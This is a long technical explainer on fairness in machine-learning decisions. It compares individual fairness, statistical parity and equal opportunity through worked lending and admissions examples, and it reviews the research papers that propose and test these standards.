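The other half of the proof shows that some fair classifier always reaches the limit. Finding the largest gap and finding the plan with the smallest average distance are dual linear programs, and a general theorem guarantees that such pairs have the same optimal value. This argument leaves out the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the maximum distance of 1 ensures that it can be met. Adding the same amount to everyone's $p$ doesn't change the gap, so one can shift the lowest value to 0. Everyone is within distance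 1 of the person with that value, so the fairness condition keeps everyone's $p$ at or below 1.

The largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance only if the distances between people also form a true metric, in which going from one person to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For the version of the condition that limits ratios, Dwork and colleagues proved only that the gap can't exceed the earthmover distance, and left the exact limit open.

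The bank with 80 loans fits the theorem. Its metric put repayers at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from defaulters. Half of group A and 30 per cent of group B would repay. Turning one group into the other means moving a fifth of its members by a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.2, which equals the bank's gap under perfect prediction.

A small distance therefore guarantees near-parity under every individually fair rule, but a large distance means only that some fair rule produces a large gap. Suppose one group is split evenly between scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and another between 0.1 and 0.9. The earthmover distance is 0.3, but a lender who uses the score as the probability of acceptance accepts half of each group. To get a gap of 0.3, the lender would have to favour people at both extremes, for example by giving each person a chance equal to the distance of their score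 from 0.5.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment consistent with this. Zhou applied Feldman and colleagues' repair to the Adult census records and measured how much individual fairness fell. It fell more when the groups were further apart in earthmover distance. For a given distance, it was more likely to fall if the groups differed in their averages than if they differed in their spread.

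Loosening the condition does not necessarily help. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) considers a version that lets outcomes differ by up to a fixed multiple of the distance between two people, and finds that the parity-satisfying predictor with the least squared error is incompatible even with this. The SAT example in the previous section shows how that can happen. Full repair put a man and a woman with the same original score 187.5 points apart, but the distance between them was zero, so the looser condition still allows no difference in their outcomes.

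### The loan advertisement

Dwork and colleagues then ask what to do when the groups are far apart. A minority makes up a tenth of the population. The metric sorts people by something like credit score into two clusters, whose members are very close to each other and very far from everyone in the other cluster. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Low-credit cluster | 90 | 90 |
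| High-credit cluster | 10 | 810 |

A lender has two advertisements, one offering better terms than the other. Suppose people in the same cluster are at distance 0, so they must all have the same chance of seeing the better one. Write $q_L$ for that chance in the low-credit cluster and $q_H$ for the chance in the high-credit cluster. The rates for the two groups are

$$s_{\text{min}} = 0.9\,q_L + 0.1\,q_H, \qquad s_{\text{maj}} = 0.1\,q_L + 0.9\,q_H,$$

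and the gap between them is

$$s_{\text{maj}} - s_{\text{min}} = 0.8\,(q_H - q_L).$$

If the lender shows the better terms to everyone with high credit and nobody else, the gap is 0.8 and the impact ratio is 0.11. The bank in the opening section that lent only north of the river had the same ratio. That bank was unfair to individuals because the side of the river they lived on had nothing to do with repayment, whereas this lender treats everyone as the metric requires.

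Parity requires $q_H = q_L$, so the lender must ignore credit, either by showing everyone the same advertisement or by drawing lots. Even the four-fifths rule would require people with low credit to have at least 76 per cent of the chance that people with high credit have. Dwork and colleagues accept that treating everyone identically is fair, but doing so disregards the lender's interests entirely.

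Not requiring parity can also cause harm, in this case to the minority. A lender that dislikes the minority can replace the worse advertisement with an openly hostile message that drives customers away. It then loses 90 of its 100 potential minority customers but only 90 of 900 from the majority, while still treating everyone in each cluster alike. So when the groups are far apart, individual fairness does not prevent a kind of discrimination that parity would stop.

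### Fair affirmative action

Their compromise, called "fair affirmative action", requires parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes the requirement of similar treatment between groups. It has two steps.

The first step gives each member of the minority a set of stand-ins from the majority, each with a probability. The probabilities must meet two requirements. Taken together, the minority's stand-ins must be spread evenly over the whole majority, or nearly so if the designer accepts a small departure from parity. Similar members of the minority must also have similar probabilities. Among the assignments that meet both requirements, the method picks the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins.

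In the second step, the lender runs the original linear program on the majority alone. The loss for each majority member now includes the lender's loss on the minority members that person stands in for. To decide about a minority applicant, the lender picks one of the applicant's stand-ins at random and treats the applicant the same way as that person.

Parity follows because the minority's stand-ins have the same distribution as the majority. The linear program enforces the similarity condition directly within the majority. Two similar people in the minority draw their stand-ins from nearly the same distribution, so their chances of each outcome are similar too.

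Between the groups, the violation has a limit. Take a minority member $x$, a majority member $y$, and the stand-ins $z$ of $x$. Then

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \;\le\; \operatorname{avg}_z |p(z) - p(y)| \;\le\; \operatorname{avg}_z d(z,y) \;\le\; d(x,y) + \operatorname{avg}_z d(x,z).$$

The difference in treatment exceeds what the metric allows by at most the average distance from $x$ to the stand-ins. The worst violation, averaged over the minority, is therefore at most the total that the first step minimised.

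In the loan advertisement, with the clusters at distance 1, the 10 minority members with high credit get high-credit stand-ins. Each of the 90 with low credit gets a low-credit stand-in with probability 1/9 and a high-credit one with probability 8/9. If the lender wants to show the better terms only to people with high credit, 90 per cent of each group will see them, including on average 80 of the 90 minority members with low credit. None of the 90 majority members with low credit will see them, although the metric treats them as identical to those 80. The average violation is 0.8, exactly the limit, so the guarantee is weak when the groups are this far apart.

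The compromise is more useful when the groups overlap, as in the example of the four applicants.

| Rule | Chances in B (scores 0.4, 0.6) | Chances in A (scores 0.5, 0.9) | Average chances in B and A | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 0.5 | $72.00 |
| Parity alone | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | $60.00 |
| Individual fairness alone | 0, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 | $29.60 |
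| Both in full | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | $6.40 |
| Fair affirmative action | 0.16, 0.24 | 0, 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | $15.04 |

Unlike in the example of the 80 loans, individual fairness costs the bank more than parity does here, because the scores are close together and the condition rules out a sharp cut-off. Fair affirmative action earns the bank more than twice as much as satisfying both standards in full. But under it, the applicant in B with a score of 0.4 has a 16 per cent chance, while the applicant in A with a score of 0.5 has none. The average violation is 0.10, well below the limit of 0.24.

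That limit is higher than the earthmover distance of 0.2 because similar members of B must have similar stand-ins. Without this requirement, the first step would match applicants by rank, 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.9, much as the Employment Service did with its percentile tables. The requirement means that the two applicants in B must share their stand-ins, which narrows the difference between them.

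A simpler scheme would impose parity and drop the comparison between the groups completely. Dwork and colleagues reject this because it would again allow the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the loan advertisement, a hostile lender could show the better terms to all 90 low-credit members of the minority and to none of the 10 with high credit. It would then show them to 90 per cent of the minority, the same rate as for the majority, while treating similar people alike within each group. The stand-ins prevent this because minority members with high credit get the treatment given to majority members with high credit.

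The method can also leave out the lender's view of the minority, for instance when the lender has done no research on that group. Dwork and colleagues left open how to handle overlapping protected groups.

Another way to reach parity is to replace the metric with one that is as close to it as possible but gives the two groups a small earthmover distance. Individual fairness under the new metric then produces parity. One argument for affirmative action supports such a change because the old metric misses potential that people had no chance to develop, which is much the same reason the regulator has in the example of the 80 loans. But anyone who trusts the old metric will see the same violations as before.

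### Where the metric could come from

All of this assumes that a metric is available, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying that assumption one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They pointed to AALIM, a cardiology project that finds patients similar to a given one so that a doctor can see what other doctors concluded, though it did not yet supply a distance. They also suggested using machine learning to find a metric within the majority and human judgement to place members of the minority in it. An expert panel could supply distances, but experts are expensive, and 1,000 people form nearly half a million pairs to assess.

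Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, tried to reduce the number of hard questions. She assumes a fair-minded human arbiter who finds it difficult to put a number on how different two people are, but easy to say whether Alice is more like Bob or more like Carol. The method picks one person as a representative and uses the easy questions to order everyone else by distance from that person. For 1,000 people, this takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. A much smaller number of numerical questions then converts the ordering into distances.

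The estimated distance between two people is the difference between their distances from the representative. Apart from rounding, this can be too small but never too large. If the representative has a score of 0.5, the estimated distance between applicants with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 is zero, because both are 0.1 from the representative. Underestimating is safe for individual fairness, because it only makes the condition stricter, but it pushes the decision-maker towards a lottery. Ilvento therefore combines several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair. Adding a second representative with a score of 0.9 would raise the estimate for these two applicants to 0.2, which is their true distance.

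*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) considers a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't write down a metric. In each round, the program makes its decisions, the regulator points out every pair of people the program treated too differently, without giving numbers, and the program adjusts. The number of serious violations grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the proof assumes that the regulator's sense of similarity follows a Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance after rescaling and mixing the features.

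Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, doubt that human judgements fit such a simple formula, or any metric. A person might find Alice very similar to Bob, and Bob very similar to Carol, but Alice quite different from Carol. They assume no formula, and their auditor needs to name only one unfairly treated pair per round. The number of rounds with a violation then grows roughly with the square root of the total number of rounds. This is faster than logarithmic growth, but violations still become rarer over time. Without a true metric, though, the earthmover distance gives only an upper limit on the parity gap. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) extends this work to panels of auditors, such as financial experts and ethicists, whom an institution hires periodically to report unfair decisions.

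These proofs mostly concern how fast a program can learn from an auditor, but experiments suggest that getting people to agree is the harder problem. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates pairs of criminal defendants from Florida and asked whether a program predicting reoffending should treat the two equally. The records came from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Each student saw 50 random pairs, and together they asked for equal treatment in 1,432 cases, about two-thirds of the total.

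Jung and colleagues then trained a separate model to respect each student's judgements. Some students' demands barely reduced accuracy, while others' left the model with no better trade-off than mixing its best predictions with random ones. The number of demands explained only part of this difference. Among students who made about 16 demands each, error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points. When the researchers pooled all the demands, they could restore full accuracy by giving up roughly a quarter of them, but those may be the cases in which fairness matters most. The students had no stake in the outcome, and Jung and colleagues caution against basing policy on their answers.

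Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to recover an actual metric. They kept answers from 20 people who said they had served on juries, each of whom rated the same 200 defendants for risk of reoffending. The learned metrics were clearly better than straight-line distance at predicting which of two defendants a person would rate closer to a third, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. The respondents also disagreed about whether to grant bail at a given level of risk. One would have granted it to 76.5 per cent of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, while others would have granted it to none.

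One response is to ask experts for less information. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) asks them only which people are equally deserving, and joins those people in a "fairness graph". It treats the judgements as subjective and noisy, and needs them for only a small sample. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) argues that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, so a metric can at least record the agreement. For example, most people would accept that a program reading CVs should treat all first names alike. Mukherjee and colleagues used a list of 1,200 popular baby names to learn metrics that removed five of seven racist, sexist or ageist associations from a set of word representations.

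Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the approach on the Adult records. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both had high incomes or both had low ones. The resulting classifier had a balanced accuracy of 79.4 per cent, against 82.9 per cent for an ordinary one. When they changed only a person's recorded marital role, its prediction stayed the same 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for the ordinary classifier. But the similarity metric in this test came from the recorded incomes, not from human judgments, so if those incomes reflect past discrimination, the metric does too.

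The newest method comes from *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It uses only easy questions of the Alice, Bob and Carol kind, and allows for wrong answers, which are more likely when the two distances are nearly equal. Olson and colleagues prove that the learned metric approaches the true one as the number of people grows, if the true one is a Mahalanobis distance. In five tests, classifiers trained on the learned metric were about as fair under the true metric, with a difference of less than 1 per cent.

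In those tests, though, the researchers generated the "true" metric at random and a computer produced the answers. They included each possible question with probability one half, or about 840,000 answers for their synthetic sets of 120 people. Wang and colleagues' respondents took an average of 71 minutes to assess 200 defendants.

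## Two methods that aim at parity and individual fairness together

Supplying a similarity metric is slow and difficult, so three of the researchers who had proposed individual fairness soon tried to learn part of one from data. *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), by Zemel, Wu and colleagues, describes a program that replaces each person's record with a simplified one meant to keep as much information as possible about the person except their group. Unlike Dwork and colleagues' linear program, it also works for people who were not in the original data.

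A more recent approach changes a finished model's predictions as little as possible to reach parity. Mathematicians have worked out when this violates individual fairness.

### From people to prototypes

The program summarises the population with a small number of prototypes, which are imaginary people with a value for every feature. It divides each real person among all the prototypes, giving larger shares to nearer ones. Write $v_k$ for prototype $k$ and $d$ for distance. Person $x$'s share in prototype $k$ is

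$$M_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}.$$

Suppose a bank uses two prototypes, and an applicant is at distance 1 from the first and distance 2 from the second. The applicant's shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Each prototype has a learned probability $w_k$ of the favourable decision. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the applicant's chance of a loan is $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.2$, or about 0.71.

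Training chooses the prototypes and their probabilities to minimise

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.$$

- $L_z$ measures how unequally the two groups use the prototypes. It takes the difference between the groups' average shares in each prototype and adds up these differences.
- $L_x$ measures lost information. The program tries to rebuild each person's record by blending the prototypes according to that person's shares, and $L_x$ is the total squared error.
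- $L_y$ measures inaccuracy in predicting the outcome.

The user sets the three weights, $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$.

If both groups use every prototype equally on average, their average predictions must be equal too. Write $\bar{M}_k^A$ and $\bar{M}_k^B$ for the groups' average shares in prototype $k$. Then

$$\text{A's average prediction} = \sum_k w_k \bar{M}_k^A = \sum_k w_k \bar{M}_k^B = \text{B's average prediction}.$$

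This holds for any values of $w_k$. An impartial party can therefore build the representation and pass it to several lenders, each of which chooses its own $w_k$.

As with the prejudice remover, though, equal averages do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose everyone in group A has a share of 0.5 in each of two prototypes, while half of group B belongs almost wholly to one prototype and half to the other. The average shares are the same in both groups. With the probabilities above, everyone in A has a prediction of 0.55, while half of B has about 0.9 and half about 0.2. A bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would therefore approve all of A but only half of B.

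The method promotes individual fairness less directly, since none of the three terms compares the predictions for similar people. Similar people get similar shares only because the shares change gradually with distance. If $d$ is an ordinary metric, two applicants at distance 0.05 have chances of a loan within about 11 per cent of each other.

The full method weakens this protection because it learns separate weights for each group, which set how much each feature counts towards distance. Zemel and colleagues wanted to allow for cases where economics grades predict success at university in one community and sporting achievement predicts it in another. But a man and a woman with identical records can get different shares, so the method fails the test of the imaginary twin. On the Adult data, the weights for men and women differed most on whether a person had never married, which counted for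 more among women.

### Credit, income and hospital records

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The protected attribute was age in the German credit data and sex in 45,222 records from the Adult data. The third set described 147,473 patients by 1,157 features. The task was to predict whether each patient would spend any days in hospital that year, and the protected attribute was being over 65.

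They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression, the prejudice remover, and a naive Bayes method that changes some training labels to equalise the groups. They tuned each method in two ways, either to minimise the parity gap or to maximise accuracy minus the gap. Their method achieved a very small gap on all three data sets and kept fairly high accuracy. The naive Bayes method did well on Adult but much worse on the hospital data. The prejudice remover was more reliable but did not match the new method overall.

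On the Adult dataset, the largest difference between men's and women's average shares in any prototype was 0.0027. With ten prototypes, for example, differences no larger than this could produce a gap in average predictions of at most 0.0135, compared with 0.19 in the recorded incomes. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation retained essentially no information about each person's sex. They also trained a program to predict the protected attribute from the shares, and its accuracy fell much closer to 0.5, the accuracy of guessing.

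But that program could only compute a weighted sum of the shares. In the two-prototype example, no such program could separate A from B, although checking whether a person's shares were equal would do so. The test therefore does not rule out that a lender with more flexible software could recover the group.

Another experiment tested the representation on a task it was not built for. The researchers removed age from the Adult records, trained the representation to predict income, and then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7 per cent lower than that of a linear predictor using the original records, and the parity gap was more than 97 per cent smaller. The smaller gap follows from the equation above, which applies to any linear prediction from the shares. The small loss of accuracy is more impressive, because the representation was not trained to predict age.

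### The consistency score

To measure individual fairness, Zemel and colleagues introduced a consistency score, which compares each person's prediction $\hat{y}_i$ with the average prediction for the $k$ people whose features are most similar:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat{y}_j\right|.$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of person $i$'s nearest neighbours. The 2013 paper misprinted the formula, adding up the neighbours' predictions instead of averaging them. With five neighbours, a classifier that accepts everyone scores 0.2 under the misprinted formula, while one that rejects everyone scores 1. AIF360's documentation once repeated the error but now gives the average.

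Under the correct formula, any constant classifier gets a perfect score. That fits the definition of individual fairness, but it makes the score a poor way to compare classifiers that select different numbers of people. Suppose a rule selects a share $s$ of people by their file numbers, which have nothing to do with their features. Its expected score is

$$1 - 2s(1-s).$$

The rule scores 0.5 if it selects half of everyone and 0.905 if it selects 5 per cent. In one of its tests on the Adult dataset, the original prejudice remover selected 5 per cent of people, so it would have scored high almost regardless of how it chose them.

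Zemel and colleagues' method had the highest consistency on all three data sets. They thought this was probably because the method preserves information about each person's features. Mapping everyone to a few prototypes also makes predictions more uniform, which would raise consistency.

The score can also be high when a few people fare badly. In a population of 1,000, a score of 0.99 could mean that ten people got the opposite decision from all their neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that Waller and colleagues raised this concern in 2025. They proposed calculating the discrepancy for each person separately. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) extends their measure by giving closer neighbours more weight, and turns it into a training penalty.

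Neither change deals with bias in the features. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that individual fairness can perpetuate inequality if the features or the metric reflect past discrimination. In the earlier example, a bank lends to everyone north of a river and nobody south of it. If location counts heavily towards distance, nearly all of a person's neighbours live on the same side of the river, so the bank scores close to 1. Only applicants near the river lower the score.

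The score also doesn't distinguish between treating someone worse than their neighbours and treating them better. Refusing a loan to one person whose neighbours all got loans lowers it by as much as giving a loan to one person whose neighbours were all refused. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* argues that measures of individual unfairness should have a direction, for example by ranking the possible decisions from worse to better.

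### Leaving parity until afterwards

*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) argues that training on a three-part objective can't reconcile accuracy, parity and individual fairness. Its method also uses prototypes but drops the parity term. It minimizes the information lost from the records and the change in the distances between people, as measured on their non-protected features.

They illustrate the need for individual fairness with a search for "Brand Strategist" on Xing, a German job site. The top ten results passed a statistical test of parity between men and women. Yet the man in first place scored 146 for work experience and 57 for education, while the woman in 30th place scored 123 and 56. Employers who read from the top would probably never reach her.

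If the law requires parity, Lahoti and colleagues suggest adjusting the results of an individually fair model afterwards. This avoids a conflict during training, but the adjustment can still treat similar people differently.

### Two students with the same predicted grade

Xu and Strohmer analyse that final adjustment in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. They assume that the model is already trained and that only its predictions and each person's group are available. Among all the corrections that achieve parity, they study the one with the smallest average squared change to the predictions.

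They use college admissions as an example. A model predicts students' grade averages from their test scores, and two equally large groups have different predictions. The best correction matches students by rank within their group and gives each matched pair the average of their two predictions. If $\hat{y}_A(k)$ and $\hat{y}_B(k)$ are the predictions at percentile $k$ in each group, both students get

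$$\bar{y}(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{y}_A(k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{y}_B(k).$$

This moves both groups to a common average distribution, the Wasserstein barycentre, much as Feldman and colleagues' repair does for features.

Suppose the predictions follow bell curves with averages of 3.2 in A and 2.8 in B, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The common distribution has an average of 3.0 and the same standard deviation, so every prediction in A falls by 0.2 and every prediction in B rises by 0.2.

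Now take a student from each group with an original prediction of 3.0. After the correction, the student in A has 2.8 and the student in B has 3.2. The Lipschitz form of individual fairness, which limits the difference in outcomes to a constant $K$ times the original distance, here requires

$$0.4 \le K \times 0,$$

which is false for every $K$, just as it was for the man and the woman with the same SAT score.

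Xu and Strohmer prove that the same conflict arises whenever two assumptions hold:

- The original predictions do not already satisfy parity.
- The correction covers every possible prediction in every group, including predictions that nobody in the group has had so far.

If the groups' distributions differ, moving them to a common distribution requires different corrections. So the corrections must map at least one prediction to two different values. The coverage assumption ensures that people from both groups could have that prediction.

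The coverage assumption matters because the conflict can disappear if the groups' predictions never overlap. Suppose A's predictions are spread evenly from 3 to 4 and B's from 1 to 2. The correction subtracts 1 in A and adds 1 in B, so that both run from 2 to 3. The strongest student in B goes from 2 to 3 and the weakest in A from 3 to 2. Their outcomes differ by no more than their original predictions did, so a constant of 1 is enough. The theorem applies only if the correction must also handle a future student in B with a prediction above 2. Xu and Strohmer reply that a useful model should be able to make a prediction for anyone.

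Adding random noise to the corrected predictions doesn't resolve the conflict. If the noise averages zero, the two students' expected predictions still differ by 0.4. If it has the same distribution in both groups, the students still face different distributions of outcomes.

The theorem still allows a method to satisfy both standards by changing the predictions more. Predicting 3.0 for everybody satisfies both, but the average squared change is 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the best correction. Xu and Strohmer exclude such solutions because they consider a prediction that ignores qualifications neither useful nor fair.

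The conflict also depends on measuring similarity by the original prediction, which Xu and Strohmer call absolute similarity. As with the repaired SAT scores, the conflict disappears under what they call relative similarity, which compares people's positions within their own groups. The correction also can't produce a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it keeps the order within each group.

### How much correction a looser standard allows

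A looser version of individual fairness requires that people whose original predictions differ by less than $\epsilon$ get outcomes that differ by less than $\delta$. Unlike the Lipschitz form, it allows two people with the same original prediction to get somewhat different outcomes.

Let $L$ be the largest amount by which the correction changes anyone's prediction. The full correction satisfies the looser standard if

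$$L \le \frac{\delta - \epsilon}{2}.$$

Two people who start less than $\epsilon$ apart end up less than $\epsilon + 2L$ apart, because the correction can move each of them by at most $L$ in opposite directions. In the example, $L$ is 0.2, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$, full parity is safe only if the college tolerates a difference of 0.5 between students who started less than 0.1 apart. A smaller tolerance would not be enough. A student in A with 2.96 goes down to 2.76 while a student in B with 3.04 goes up to 3.24, so a gap of 0.08 becomes 0.48, and as the starting gap approaches 0.1, the final gap approaches 0.5.

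If the college would not accept that, Xu and Strohmer propose a partial correction. Each prediction moves a fraction $t$ of the way to its fully corrected value:

$$f_t(y) = (1-t)\,y + t\,f(y),$$

where $f(y)$ is the full correction for that person's group. They show that these partial corrections have the least squared error for the amount of disparity they leave. Together they form a frontier, along which disparity can fall only if squared error rises. The largest change is now $tL$, so the correction can go up to

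$$t = \frac{\delta - \epsilon}{2L}$$

and still be certain to meet the looser standard.

| Fraction of full correction | Average predictions in A and B | Average squared change | Results for two students with 3.0 (A and B) | Tolerance needed if $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 and 2.80 | 0 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.15 and 2.85 | 0.0025 | 2.95 and 3.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.10 and 2.90 | 0.01 | 2.90 and 3.10 | 0.3 |
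| 1 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 0.04 | 2.80 and 3.20 | 0.5 |

Making half the correction removes half the disparity and needs half the extra tolerance of the full correction, but causes only a quarter of the squared error. No partial correction satisfies the Lipschitz form, though, because any separation between the two students violates it.

By the same reasoning, if a trained model keeps similar people's predictions within some tolerance of each other, adjusting those predictions for parity can widen the tolerance by up to $2L$. Lahoti and colleagues suggest leaving parity to a later adjustment, which can therefore reduce individual fairness in proportion to the adjustment's size.

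Xu and Strohmer tested the corrections on data about 20,454 law students, whose grades they predicted with race as the protected attribute, and on crime rates in 1,994 American communities. For the law students, they estimated that the full correction changed a linear model's predictions by at most 0.959. The full correction's guarantee therefore requires $\delta$ to exceed $\epsilon$ by about 1.92. This figure is probably too high, because the estimate combines the worst possible stretching of the predictions with the largest prediction in the sample.

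They then showed that tolerances of 30, 60 and 90 per cent of that amount allow the first 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the frontier. These percentages follow directly from the formula for $t$, so they do not measure how often similar students got very different predictions.

### Later methods and what they measure

Benítez-Peña and colleagues list 16 works that address group and individual fairness together, including those by Zemel and by Xu and Strohmer. Most of the methods act during training. Nine of the 16 use the Adult data, and nine have public code. The review compares how the methods work and how much computation they need, rather than ranking them by how much they improve fairness.

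The methods also target different standards. GIFair, from 2024, combines penalties for group and individual unfairness with an adversary trained to predict people's groups. A method by Small and colleagues from the same year adjusts cut-offs after training to combine a similarity condition with equalised odds, which compares the groups' error rates instead of their selection rates. A 2022 method called accurate fairness is meant to produce parity by treating each individual accurately. Perfectly accurate predictions satisfy parity only if the base rates are equal, so whether the method achieves parity must depend on the data.

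*SenSeI* (2020), which is not on the review's list, reports that training for individual fairness also improved measures of group fairness. One of its measures of individual fairness is how often a program classifies a written comment the same way across 50 variations that should not matter. Kearns and colleagues do without a metric by equalising error rates across people, with each person's rate taken over many decisions, such as applications to many schools, but their method does not aim at parity.

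Han, Lee and colleagues (2023) report gains on statistical parity itself with *DualFair*, one of the methods in the review. They train a program to create a counterpart of each person with the opposite sex or another race. The program also changes features that depend on the protected attribute, such as age and family relationship. A neural network then learns to represent each person and their counterpart by similar lists of numbers, while giving every group's lists the same overall distribution. The training also preserves useful information.

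The table compares logistic regression on the original records and on DualFair's representation, with sex as the protected attribute. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome being predicted above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The individual gap is the average difference between the predictions for a person and their counterpart.

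| Data | Ranking accuracy, before and after | Parity gap, before and after | Individual gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 and 0.800 | 0.193 and 0.029 | 0.081 and 0.064 |
| German credit | 0.758 and 0.729 | 0.065 and 0.006 | 0.177 and 0.145 |
| COMPAS | 0.735 and 0.724 | 0.118 and 0.040 | 0.087 and 0.041 |
| Law students | 0.852 and 0.779 | 0.046 and 0.053 | 0.049 and 0.036 |

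Both gaps shrank on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, the law student data, only the individual gap shrank. Both gaps also shrank on two other data sets, where the task was to predict a number instead of a category. But on Adult, DualFair had the lowest ranking accuracy of the ten methods tested.

Han and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, ordinary logistic regression trained on the original records plus the artificial counterparts. On COMPAS, it had a ranking accuracy of 0.732, a parity gap of 0.044 and an individual gap of 0.029. Its parity gap was slightly larger than DualFair's, but it did better on the other two measures. On Adult, it also had a smaller individual gap than DualFair and had a ranking accuracy of 0.902, but its parity gap was 0.161.

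These gains do not contradict Xu and Strohmer's theorem, because the two papers compare different pairs of people. In the college example, suppose a student in A with a prediction of 3.2 is matched with a student in B with 2.8, because each is average for their group. The full correction gives both 3.0, so the individual gap is zero by Han and colleagues' measure. But the two students who started with 3.0 still end up 0.4 apart.

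## Credit scores, equal opportunity and what happens to borrowers afterwards

Statistical parity does not depend on who would repay a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two group standards that do, and used American credit scores to estimate what each would cost a lender. Hardt, who had earlier worked with Dwork on individual fairness, then co-wrote a second study that used the same scores to examine whether such rules leave borrowers better off.

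### Comparing people who would repay

Equal opportunity requires a lender to accept the same share of repayers in every group. Equalised odds adds the requirement that the lender accept the same share of defaulters in every group. Let $t_g$ be the share of group $g$'s repayers who get a loan, and $f_g$ the share of its defaulters who do. For two groups $A$ and $B$, equal opportunity means $t_A = t_B$, and equalised odds means $t_A = t_B$ and $f_A = f_B$.

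The bank that makes 80 loans and predicts repayment perfectly meets both standards, because it accepts every repayer and no defaulter in either group. The ten swaps that produce parity violate both standards, because every repayer in B then gets a loan but only 40 of the 50 in A do.

Hardt and colleagues have two objections to parity. First, a lender can meet it while accepting unreliable applicants from one group, as in Dwork and colleagues' self-fulfilling prophecy. This can also happen by accident when the lender has few past records from that group. Second, when base rates differ between groups, parity rules out perfect prediction, even though they say perfect prediction can hardly count as discrimination. Their own standards always permit perfect prediction, so lenders can meet them more easily as predictions improve. Under parity, differing base rates cause some error that better data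 can't remove.

Equalised odds resembles individual fairness under the metric that sets the distance between any two repayers to 0, but it only compares group averages. A bank could accept the repayers in group A who live north of a river and refuse those who live south of it. It would still satisfy equalised odds if it accepted the same shares of repayers and defaulters in group B as in group A.

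### Setting a threshold for each group

A real lender can judge applicants only by a score. Suppose a bank gains $100 when a borrower repays and loses $400 when one defaults, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. The score sorts its 800 applicants into four bands.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
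| 0.9 | 490 | 20 | $50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 20 | −$50 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 | −$150 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 40 | −$250 |

The bank makes the most money by lending only to the top band. It then lends to 81 per cent of the people in A who would repay, but only 33 per cent of those in B.

For parity, the bank tries every selection rate that both groups could share, lends to the highest-scoring applicants in each group until it reaches that rate, and keeps the rate with the highest total profit. For equal opportunity, it does the same with the share of repayers who get loans. The most profitable share here is 78 per cent, which means lending to the top three bands in B and to most of the top band in A.

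Equalised odds is harder, because one threshold per group usually can't match the groups' acceptance rates for both repayers and defaulters. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving each group two thresholds and lending with a fixed probability to applicants whose scores fall between them. In the example, the bank accepts 67 per cent of repayers and 26 per cent of defaulters in both groups by giving applicants in A's top band an 83 per cent chance of a loan and applicants in B's third band a 41 per cent chance.

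All these adjustments are made to an existing score and need only that score and the applicant's group. They also treat people with the same score differently. Under equal opportunity, the bank lends to someone in group B with a 0.5 chance of repaying and refuses someone in group A with a 0.7 chance. American lenders could face legal challenges if they set thresholds by race.

### What each rule cost on real scores

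Hardt and colleagues applied the rules to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale of 300 to 850. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers, and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even at the score where 82 per cent of people don't default. That score is 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates. A bad loan therefore costs the lender about 4.6 times what a good one earns.

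| Lending rule | Invented example: loans to A and B | Invented example: profit | 2003 scores: share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 490 and 20 | $25,500 | 100% |
| One threshold for all | 490 and 20 | $25,500 | 99.3% |
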